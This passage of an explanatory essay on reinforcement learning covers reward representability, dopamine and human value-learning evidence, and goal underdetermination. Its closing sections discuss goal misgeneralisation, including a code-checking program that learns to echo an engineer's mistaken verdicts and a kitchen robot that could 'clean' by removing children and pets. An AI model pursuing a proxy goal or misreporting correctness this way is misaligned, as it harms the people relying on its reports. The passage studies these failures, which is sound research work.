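Here f is roughly the chance of an error in each transmission, α is the penalty for an error and β is the penalty for each time the message is sent. If α is 100, f is 0.1 and β is 1, sending the message once gives a reward of −11, twice −3 and three times −3.1, so an agent can find by trial and error that twice is best. But no value of N produces a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair errors with much less extra data than repetition needs. Glukhov concludes that an agent trained to maximise a single reward could not invent a block code.

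That conclusion is too strong. Changing N can't produce a block code because every option in that search is a repetition, but an agent with more options might find one. In 2022, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaTensor, which found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. But people had first turned the problem into a game with defined moves, which supports Roitblat's point about how much designers supply.

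The kitchen robot also might not need all the abilities that Silver and colleagues list. Glukhov points out that it could keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of the children and the pets, which would take perception and planning but very little social intelligence. Maximising the reward therefore requires an ability only if no easier behaviour earns as much, and a designer has to think of an easier behaviour before blocking it.

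Language models are also a difficult case for the claim, because they learn most of their language through another kind of learning, before any training on reward. Reward alone might still have been enough to teach it.

### When one number can represent a goal

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues by challenging the idea that reward can be a single number. Bowling and colleagues worked out what this idea requires. They treated a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A reward represents the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as those preferences. They proved that a reward that depends only on the current step can do this if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

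**Completeness** requires that, for any two outcomes, we either prefer one or are indifferent. Indifference is different from having no view. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will prefer the apple plus a penny to the banana, but someone who can't rank a just outcome against a merciful one may still be unable to rank them after a slight improvement to one. Numbers can't represent this inability to rank, because if two numbers are equal, increasing one makes it the larger.

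**Transitivity** requires that if we prefer X to Y and Y to Z, we also prefer X to Z. Suppose a traveller takes the cheaper of two flights unless the prices are within £20 of each other, in which case she takes the faster one. Flight X costs £100 and takes six hours, Y costs £115 and takes four, and Z costs £130 and takes two. She prefers Z to Y and Y to X, but X to Z, so we cannot give each flight a number such that she always prefers the flight with the higher number.

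**Independence.** If we prefer an apple to a banana, we must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit can break this condition. Suppose an animal's goal is to get as much food as possible while keeping its average risk no higher than 3 (our numbers):

| Plan | Average food | Average risk |
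|---|---|---|
| Far field | 10 | 4 |
| Near field | 4 | 2 |
| Far field half the time, otherwise home | 5 | 2 |
| Near field half the time, otherwise home | 2 | 1 |

The far field exceeds the limit, so the near field is better. But if the animal stays home half the time whichever field it uses, both plans are within the limit and the far field is better.

**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would like a free pound, but would not accept any risk of death to get it, breaks this condition. To them, the pound is better than nothing if it carries no risk and worse than nothing if it carries any, so no level of risk makes the two equally good. In 1953, Melvin Hausner dropped this condition and represented preferences with several numbers instead of one.

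These four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give every history a number, u, and we can then define the reward for each step as the change in u. Without the fifth condition, this reward could depend on everything that happened before.

**Temporal γ-indifference.** If we add the same first step, t, to two histories, the difference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), but the preference can't reverse. In symbols, for any history h,

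u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Someone who likes variety breaks this condition, because eating pasta today makes curry better than pasta tomorrow, and eating curry today makes pasta better.

Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from their behaviour and may still meet the conditions. That is possible, but we would then need a way to find out people's goals without relying on their choices. The theorem also establishes only whether a suitable reward exists, not whether training on it would give an agent the matching goal.

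### Two choices that have to match

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no reward of this kind can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In a simpler version, the agent chooses between A and B twice and should make the same choice both times, either A-A or B-B.

If the reward depends only on the present step, with r₁ for the first choice and r₂ for the second, the returns are:

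A-A: r₁(A) + γr₂(A)

B-B: r₁(B) + γr₂(B)

A-B: r₁(A) + γr₂(B)

B-A: r₁(B) + γr₂(A)

The returns for A-A and B-B contain the same four terms as those for A-B and B-A, so the two pairs have equal sums. A-A and B-B therefore cannot both have higher returns than both A-B and B-A. Suppose r₁ is 3 for A and 1 for B, r₂ is 2 for A and 4 for B, and there is no discounting. A-A and B-B both have a return of 5, but A-B has 7 and B-A has 3.

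Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state at the second choice includes the first choice, the designer can give a reward of 1 for A after A or B after B, and 0 for anything else. A-A and B-B then have a return of 1, and the other two sequences have a return of 0. The reward still depends only on the current state and action, because the state now records the first choice.

Another solution is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies that do not act at random. In our example, let one reward be +1 for choosing A first and −1 for choosing A second, and let another be the reverse. We then accept any behaviour that totals at least zero on both rewards. A-A and B-B total zero on both, while A-B and B-A each total −1 on one. The agent must then meet two minimum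 requirements instead of maximising one sum.

Tasks like this are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 at a time, and nearly every setting produced some sets that no single reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from each other, the fewer sets a reward could express. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

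### The neglected agent

We learn a great deal about rewards and environments from these results, but very little about agents. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the whole field has this imbalance. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, actions and rewards we used for the maze, but they have no standard model of an agent. Q-learning is only one way an agent might work.

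In the usual theory, the environment and the reward determine which policies are best, and the agent is just a means of finding one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this view behaviourist, and they want to balance it with a theory of agents. They also criticise the assumption that learning ends when an agent finds a solution, and they want researchers to be more aware of the reward hypothesis's conditions when they use it.

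Hadi's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* describes a journal club in March 2026 where Abel presented one possible model of an agent. The agent has a limited number of internal states, a rule for updating them and a policy that maps them to actions. Staddon's description of an animal has the same form but doesn't limit the number of states. An agent with limited states can't preserve every difference between histories, and which ones it loses may depend on how it is built as well as on its rewards. The psychologist Alison Gopnik added that a theory or a model of the world is a way to compress a long history into a manageable state.

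### An evolutionary response

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest treating learning as continual adaptation, but they do not define adaptation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) takes a definition from evolution. Natural selection can improve what organisms already do, but evolution also keeps producing new ways to live. An organism only has to be good enough to survive in its niche.

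They accept Bowling's theorem but argue that living things don't meet two of its conditions. Completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no one can rank as better or worse solutions. Independence fails because an animal's temperature, water and acidity have lethal limits, so each need is more like the risk limit in our foraging example than a quantity to maximise.

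The argument about completeness is weak. Neither grass nor a grasshopper ever has to choose which of the two to be, so our inability to rank them does not show that either has incomplete preferences.

The argument about independence is stronger, although an ordinary reward can come close to representing such a limit. In the foraging example, the best plan is to visit the far field three quarters of the time and otherwise stay home, which gives an average of 7.5 units of food at a risk of 3. If we subtract 2.5 units of food for each unit of risk, the far field is worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as staying home, and the near field is worth 4 − 5 = −1. The best plan then maximises reward, but so does going to the far field every time.

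Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. An engineer chooses a program's reward, while an animal's rewards may come from its need to keep its body within limits that evolution set. But evolution can begin only with things that already maintain and copy themselves. They therefore trace the explanation back to a set of chemical reactions that speed each other up, and a container that forms from their products and keeps the molecules together. The reactions and the container's formation would each run down without the other. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have not shown how anything similar would start an evolutionary process in a brain.

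Abel answered at the journal club that whether rewards can represent preferences is a separate question from where the preferences come from. This seems right, since an engineer and evolution could in principle produce the same reward. But "Reward is enough" is still incomplete as an account of natural intelligence, because it starts with an agent that already has a reward.

### A common currency

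The neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward at the same meeting on practical grounds. People can compare things as different as an apple and a walk on the beach, and he argued that their brains do this with a common currency, roughly dopamine. He thought that people may seem to break the conditions for a single reward because their limited brains use shortcuts to estimate value. Hadi reports that DeWeese and Abel agreed that it is useful to know what the reward hypothesis assumes, whether or not we accept it.

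An animal that can do only one thing at a time must settle such comparisons somehow, but our traveller can choose between any two flights even though no single number represents her preferences. We therefore need evidence from the brain as well as from choices. Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2024 study in which individual dopamine neurons signalled errors about different features of a situation instead of one overall error. This counts against the simplest version of a common currency, though the brain might still combine these signals before it acts.

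## Do people and animals learn by updating reward values?

For nearly thirty years, many neuroscientists have thought that brains update values much as temporal-difference programs do, and that dopamine, a chemical some neurons release to influence others, carries the prediction error. Some animal experiments strongly support this. In people, recent studies suggest that memory and habit account for much of what researchers had attributed to value updating.

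### Why dopamine looked like a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw a light and then got a bit of apple or juice. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* explains that the neurons at first did not respond to the light, but fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they fired faster when the light appeared instead. If no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual rate.

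The temporal-difference error changes in the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting and the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on:

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved like this. Researchers already knew that dopamine affects the connections between neurons and plays a part in addiction and schizophrenia. Now they had an equation for what dopamine might be doing, and could test the equation's predictions.

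Recordings alone cannot establish whether dopamine causes the learning. Optogenetics let experimenters test this by making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off with a laser. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used it to study Kamin's blocking effect, in which animals learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the food. When they stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue. Other experimenters found that briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

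In mice, the dopamine level reflects the predicted value when a stimulus appears and the prediction error when the outcome arrives. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* changed the activity at each of these moments and found that learning depended on the response to the outcome.

Another experiment tested whether dopamine follows value itself or changes in value. In *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter, a defender of the standard view describes how his group put mice in a virtual environment and suddenly teleported them towards or away from a reward. If a jump forward raises the value of the mouse's position from 0.5 to 0.8, the error is +0.3, and the reverse jump gives −0.3. Dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones.

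But dopamine may also help animals learn which events follow others, as well as how valuable those events are. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning that one event followed another. The rats learned to associate the first event with the second, even when the second was only another neutral cue. They did not treat the first event as valuable, as they should have if the stimulation had added value to it. This is closer to what Tolman thought rats learned in a maze. Some dopamine neurons also respond to threats or movements rather than rewards.

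### Looking back from the reward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals work out what causes a reward. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay from the same laboratory in The Transmitter, gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person looks back for a possible cause, settles on the restaurant and avoids it in future. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough to look back for its cause.

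The difference from value learning is easiest to see with numbers (ours). Suppose a bell rings 100 times and food arrives 20 times, always just after a bell. Looking forward, the chance of food after a bell is 20/100, or 0.2. Looking back, the chance that a bell came before the food is 20/20, or 1. An animal that knows how often both events occur can turn the second figure into the first:

P(food after bell) = P(bell before food) × number of foods / number of bells = 1 × 20/100 = 0.2

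It can therefore learn to predict food by searching its memory only when food arrives, instead of checking its prediction at every moment after every bell. A cue can come before every reward without causing it. For example, a lamp that is always on comes before all the food, so the model subtracts how often a cue is present overall from how often it comes before reward.

Jeong and colleagues compared their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), with a standard value-learning model in 11 experiments, and ANCCR did better in each. In one experiment, mice repeatedly received sugar without warning. Their dopamine response grew with repetition, as ANCCR predicted, whereas the standard model predicted that it would shrink.

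Defenders of value learning reply that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of it. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that his group had repeated the tests and could explain most of the results with other versions, although it had not yet published this work. They also point to results that ANCCR does not easily explain. It does not reproduce the brief rises and falls after teleporting, according to The Transmitter's essay. It also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a reward with a 90 per cent chance fails to arrive than when one with a 10 per cent chance does. Value learning explains this difference without them, because the errors are −0.9 and −0.1.

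Namboodiri answers that if researchers can always find another version that fits, no experiment can refute the theory. For example, dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. In the original theory this rise should not last, because each late error raises the values of earlier moments until there is no error left. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that the theory can produce a lasting rise if we assume that value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. Namboodiri objects that researchers use different versions for different experiments, and that no single version explains them all.

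That is a fair complaint, but supporters of ANCCR have also added assumptions. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue less when a second cue announces them, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as alike, so that every announced reward still supports the link between "some cue" and reward. This may be true, but it needs to be tested separately.

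The spacing of rewards is a harder problem for the standard model. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. Sixty pairings of a cue and a reward, one minute apart, should therefore teach a mouse about as much as six pairings ten minutes apart. In a value learner with a fixed step size of 0.1, sixty pairings take the cue's value from 0 to 0.998, but six take it only to 0.47.

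ANCCR explains this because its memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are rare. But relative timing also matters in other theories. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) predicts learning from how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come. The spacing result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed step size than it is evidence that animals learn by looking back.

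### Planning and repetition in two steps

Even if people store values, they might choose by planning rather than by those values. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task designed to distinguish the two. A participant first chooses between options A and B. A usually leads to a second stage, X, and occasionally to another, Y, while B does the reverse. At X or Y, the participant chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning change slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

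Suppose A leads to X 70 per cent of the time, and you choose A, happen to reach Y and win. A model-free learner, which strengthens choices that led to reward, becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner notices that Y is now more promising and that B is the better way to get there. If the win raises the planner's estimate of Y from 0.5 to 0.6 while X stays at 0.5, the two options are worth:

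A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The strategies therefore make different predictions after a rare transition:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat A | Repeat A |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat A | Switch to B |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch to B | Repeat A |

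Daw's participants showed a mixture of the two patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but they also took account of whether the transition was rare. Many later studies found the same mixture in healthy adults, and researchers concluded that people combine planning with model-free learning.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how one group came to doubt this. The researchers set out to study habits but found that reward sometimes had a negative effect, which neither strategy could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities in the instructions with a story about physical causes and effects. On average, participants then behaved much more like pure planners, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

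The researchers showed in simulations that a planner with a mistaken model of the task can appear to mix planning with model-free learning. Suppose someone thinks that a rare transition means the routes have swapped (our example). After choosing A, reaching Y and winning, this person expects A to lead to Y again. This reverses the estimates above, to 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B, so the person repeats A. The person is planning, but the standard analysis counts the choice as model-free. If the person believes in the swap only some of the time, their choices will look like a mixture of the two strategies.

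The story may have both cleared up people's confusion and encouraged them to plan, so the result does not rule out model-free learning in people. But a mixed pattern of choices is not enough to show that someone learns this way. Evidence from rats is similar. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write and improve short programs that predict an animal's choices. For rats doing a two-step task, the programs usually contained both model-based and model-free values, but the researchers could typically remove the model-free values with little or no loss of accuracy.

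### A memory and a habit

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for value updating in a simpler task. Participants saw pictures one at a time and learned which of three keys was correct for each. Each block had two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time, can hold the correct keys for two pictures but not easily for six, so people should depend more on whatever slower learning they have in the larger blocks.

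Collins analysed seven data sets from a total of 594 participants, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. The feedback was always accurate in six data sets, but in the seventh, with 34 participants, it was sometimes misleading, so combining the results of several attempts was useful.

The mistakes were especially informative because every picture had two wrong keys. Suppose someone has pressed one of them twice and the other never. If people learn by updating values, the first key has lost value, so the next mistake should more often be the other key. In blocks with only a few pictures, participants did avoid their earlier mistakes. In blocks of six, this tendency was not detectable in four of the five data sets that had such blocks. In two data sets, participants late in the larger blocks instead tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

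To explain this, Collins combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever key the person presses, right or wrong. The equations for slow value updating and for this habit-like process differ in one place:

Value: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Habit: H ← H + α(1 − H)

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If both strengths start at 0.33 and α is 0.1, one wrong press lowers Q to 0.30 but raises H to 0.40.

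The combination of memory and habit fitted best in all seven data sets. Collins compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the observed choices under the model. Lower scores are better. In the six data sets with accurate feedback, the winning model had seven parameters, as did two of its main value-updating rivals, so it did not win by having more parameters. The criterion ranks the models but does not measure how many more choices the winner would predict. The size of the effect is easier to judge from people's mistakes, because the value-updating models predicted that people would still clearly avoid earlier errors in large blocks, but people mostly did not.

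In a simulated choice between two options, Collins's habit process, which ignores outcomes, performed no better than chance by itself. This fits Thorndike's argument against Stevenson Smith that such a habit is useless for learning. But when a simple memory of each option's last outcome guided half of the decision, the simulated agent chose the better option more often, and the habit process strengthened that choice. The agent's preferences then looked much like those of a value learner, and researchers could easily mistake one for the other in an ordinary experiment with two options.

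Value still has some role in Collins's explanation. Working memory in this model uses outcomes, and for the data set with misleading feedback it can average them over a few trials, using an equation much like value updating. The evidence is against a slow, high-capacity store of values. Such a store may still exist, because a model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted less well overall. And when experimenters test people some time after learning, without feedback, the results agree with standard value learning.

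### What people remember about past rewards

In Collins's task, value updating did worse than one particular alternative. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole family of value-updating models at once. The 862 participants chose among four options in blocks of 150 choices. Each option was worth between 1 and 100 points, and the number drifted over time. The researchers fitted each model to 80 per cent of the participants and tested it on 86 people whose data they had not used. Guessing would predict 25 per cent of choices correctly.

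| Model | What it uses to predict the next choice | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | A value for each option and a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| Flexible version | The same information, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Context model | Also lets the other options affect each update | 65.4% |
| Memory model | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
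| Recurrent network | Any pattern it can learn from past choices and rewards | 68.3% |

A recurrent network passes its internal state from one step to the next, so it can learn what to remember. Its score estimates how predictable these choices are.

The researchers replaced the standard model's equations with small neural networks that could learn almost any rule, but gave them the same limited information. The networks learned nearly the same rule as the standard model and predicted choices no better, apart from a 0.2 percentage point difference that could easily be chance. The standard model's weakness was therefore the limited information it stored, not its rule for updating values.

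The memory model matched the recurrent network, and its parts are easier to interpret. It still gives each option a value, but it calculates the chosen option's new value from the latest reward and its memory of earlier rewards, without using that option's old value. It therefore has no prediction error. Some of its memory variables hold the last few rewards, while others reflect the whole history and may provide a baseline for how rewarding the block has been.

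The main memory variable seems to measure how sensitive a person currently is to reward. It rises a little after large rewards and falls a little after small ones. When it is high, a small difference in points makes a large difference to the option's value. It also predicted how quickly participants responded, although the researchers had fitted the model only to the participants' choices. As a block goes on, the same number of points produces a higher value, which can help people shift from exploring the options to staying with a good one.

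People also respond to trends in reward in a way that the standard model does not predict. Suppose an option starts with a value of 50 and the step size is 0.5. If the option gives rewards of 40 and then 60, its value moves to 45 and then 52.5. If it gives 80 and then 60, its value moves to 65 and then 62.5. The standard model therefore predicts that people are more likely to stay with the option in the second case, but they were more likely to stay when the reward had risen. The memory model reproduced this, along with people's tendency to choose the same option many times in a row.

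The researchers fitted a single model to everyone, which is a weakness because a network with a good memory might do better partly by identifying what kind of person is playing. Eckstein and colleagues concluded from further checks that this did not explain their main results, though it may have contributed to them. They also paid participants by the hour, with no bonus for points, so people might learn differently when more depends on the outcome.

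Kasenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the same data by a different method. In their programs, the latest reward overwrites the chosen option's value, while the values of the other options drift towards a recent average. If people learn this way, the last reward from an option should encourage them to choose it again, but earlier rewards from it should encourage them to switch. The researchers found this odd pattern in the data. Their programs for fruit flies choosing between odours, however, still used prediction errors, with a learning rate that changed over time. The kind of learning may depend on the species or the task.

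### Results that would separate the explanations

In most of these experiments, people choose the better option more often, so it is hard to tell whether reward or repetition has strengthened the choice. An experimenter could separate the two effects by assigning the choices. Suppose a participant follows a computer's instructions to pick A 20 times and B 40 times, while a second task keeps working memory busy. A brings a reward 16 times and B 8 times. The next day, the participant chooses freely, without feedback.

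Slow value updating predicts that the participant will prefer A, which was rewarded 80 per cent of the time, over B, which was rewarded 20 per cent of the time. Collins's habit process predicts a preference for B, because the participant picked it twice as often as A. Choosing A would favour value updating, as long as participants could not recall that A had usually been rewarded. Choosing B would be evidence against value updating.

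We could test whether an animal will work to see a neutral cue after experimenters have paired the cue with dopamine stimulation but never with a reward. If it will, dopamine has probably given the cue value. If the animal has only learned what the cue leads to, as in the rat experiments above, that counts against the standard theory. The theory would also gain support if one version, with its settings fixed in advance, could predict the effects of teleporting and reward spacing, and the steady rise in dopamine near a reward.

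### How much behaviour is at stake

Even clear answers to these questions would apply mainly to repeated choices for points, food or drink. In January 2026, six researchers debated how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains. According to Sensorimotor AI, Eli Sennesh and Fritz Sommer estimated 10 per cent, Adam Lowet and Anne Collins 10 to 20, Niels Leadholm 20 and Tom Ringstrom 20 to 30.

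These percentages are the opinions of a handful of people, not measurements. Nobody has an agreed way to count behaviour, so it is unclear what the percentages refer to. Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning in the debate, reasoned partly from the size of the basal ganglia, the brain structures most associated with it. They make up about 1.5 per cent of the human brain, but a small structure can influence a great deal of behaviour. Collins added that people use "reinforcement learning" to mean different things in engineering, psychology and neuroscience.

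Ringstrom thought reinforcement learning could explain nothing about how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career. Sennesh made a related criticism of laboratory tasks. When experimenters train a monkey to look left or right for a reward, they have already chosen the monkey's goal, and they tend to treat anything else it does as misbehaviour. Lowet agreed that this was a problem but said no one had yet found an experiment for studying how animals choose their own goals.

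## Why reward and behaviour do not determine a goal

An experimenter who gives a monkey juice for looking left decides what earns the juice, but not what the monkey is trying to do. The monkey may want the juice, or it may only have learned to look left when a light comes on. Developers often assume that a program pursues whatever they rewarded. With other people, we usually infer what they want from how they act. Both inferences are underdetermined, because several incompatible goals usually fit the evidence.

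### A coin at the end of a corridor

Suppose a program starts in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, numbered from left to right, and a coin always lies on square 7. The program gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, and the attempt ends when the program reaches the coin or either end of the corridor. Walking straight to the coin takes three moves, so with a discount rate of 0.9 the return is 0.81.

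A program whose goal is to reach the coin and one whose goal is to go right will both get 0.81 on every attempt. As with the food that was always in the north-east corner, we can tell them apart only if someone moves the coin:

| Position of the coin | Return if the goal is the coin | Return if the goal is to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Square 7, as in training | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Square 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
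| Square 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Moving the coin to square 6 does not show whether the program's goal is to reach the coin or to go right, because a program that goes right will step on the coin anyway. To distinguish the two goals, we need a situation in which they would lead to different actions.

The designer could include such situations in training. If the coin lay on square 1 in one attempt out of a hundred, always going right would have an average return of 0.802 instead of 0.81, so the reward would favour reaching the coin, but only by 1 per cent. Other goals would still fit the reward perfectly. For example, a program that approaches anything yellow would follow a yellow coin to either end, and we could discover that it was following the colour only by adding a yellow object that is not a coin. Similarly, Skinner's pigeon that pecked for red and ignored green had collected every reinforcer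 meant for matching colours.

### When training is ambiguous between goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general lemma about such cases. It has three assumptions:

- Training is ambiguous between the reward and some other goal. In every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- The other goal diverges substantially from the reward. In some situation outside training, every policy that is best for the other goal earns far less reward than the agent could have earned.
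- The training method may produce any agent that acts optimally in all the training situations.

By the lemma, training may then produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal in new situations, which is goal misgeneralisation. The proof uses an agent that does whatever is best for the other goal, both in training and outside it. Because training is ambiguous, this agent's behaviour in training is also optimal for the reward, so the method may produce this agent. Outside training, it earns far less reward than it could.

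The lemma depends mostly on the third assumption. Friedl and colleagues define "may" by what the developers know, so the lemma gives no probability that the wrong goal will emerge. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. If developers had good reason to think that their method learns about coins more readily than about directions, the lemma would not apply to the corridor. They would then be relying on knowledge of the method as well as of the reward, and would need experiments on trained agents to learn how the method behaves.

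The lemma also assumes an ideal agent that chooses an optimal policy for each new situation. The failure therefore comes from the agent's goal and not from a lack of skill, but no real program is this capable.

Friedl and colleagues mainly ask whether developers can train a system to report honestly on things the developers cannot check. In one example, a program learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, a program that says whether the code is correct gets the same reward in training as one that says what the engineer would say. The two programs give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

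If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the reward favours the wrong goal. Suppose the engineer reviews 100 pieces of code and wrongly approves 10 that have the same kind of bug. A program that always judges the code correctly will match 90 of the engineer's verdicts, while one that has learned to imitate the engineer can match all 100.

### From behaviour back to a reward

An observer who does not know an agent's reward has to start from what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward for which the observed behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for this problem. The intended uses were teaching a program a skill by example and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, maximises.

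Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that one of these is always a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested excluding such answers by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. A reward of zero is then the worst choice, because under it no policy outperforms any other. But this rule only selects among rewards that fit the behaviour, and it can select the wrong one. Someone who only very slightly prefers tea may order it every time. If we choose the reward that makes tea beat coffee by the widest margin, we will wrongly conclude that this person hates coffee.

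### Adding a potential

The alternatives to the true reward need not be as empty as zero. Suppose we give every state s a number, Φ(s), which we call its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the kind of reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved to be safe. To see why it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, we can add up the changes along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and discount each one as usual:

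[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. That last term is zero if the path ends, because we set the potential of the final state to zero, and discounting shrinks it to zero if the path goes on forever. The sum is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state changes by this same amount, so the best policy does not change.

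For example, suppose an agent at home gets a reward of 1 for reaching a café, and γ is 0.9. It can go through the park, or through the market and then the square. We choose potentials of 2 for home, 0 for the park, 5 for the market, 1 for the square and 0 for the café:

| Route | Original rewards | Original return | New rewards | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, café | 0, 1 | 0.90 | −2, 1 | −1.10 |
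| Market, square, café | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 2.5, −4.1, 0 | −1.19 |

Both returns fall by 2, the potential of home, so the park route still returns 0.09 more. But the two sets of rewards are very different. In the new set, entering the market earns 2.5 and arriving at the café, the last stop on the market route, earns nothing. Someone who watches the agent walk through the park every day cannot tell which set of rewards it has.

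Adding a constant to every reward can be a form of potential-based shaping. With γ at 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward for each step. If the task never ends, this does not change which behaviour is optimal. If it does end, the final state must have a potential of zero, so the constant no longer cancels, and an extra reward of 1 per step can give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

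Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment or the original reward, we can't rule out that a bonus of any other form may change the best policy.

### What different kinds of data reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what several kinds of data can't tell us about a reward. For each kind, it identifies which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same, assuming an unlimited amount of data from one environment.

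A perfectly rational agent reveals only which actions are best. If it always chooses an apple over a banana, the apple might give a reward of 1 and the banana 0.9, or the banana might give −100.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about how strongly it prefers one option to another. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, its choices follow the formula that developers use for people's preferences between two answers, but with the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how consistent the agent is. With β at 1, an agent that chooses the apple over the banana 73 per cent of the time values the apple about 1 more. We can infer this only if we know β, because a difference of 2 with β at 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 1 with β at 2.

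Researchers can apply the same formula when people compare two examples of behaviour. The main results are:

| Data | Changes to the reward that we could not detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β | Adding a potential; moving reward between the possible results of an action |
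| Recordings of that agent's behaviour | The same changes, and any change in situations it can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Adding a potential that is equal in all starting states; any change in situations the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of attempts, down to single steps | Only changes to steps that are impossible |

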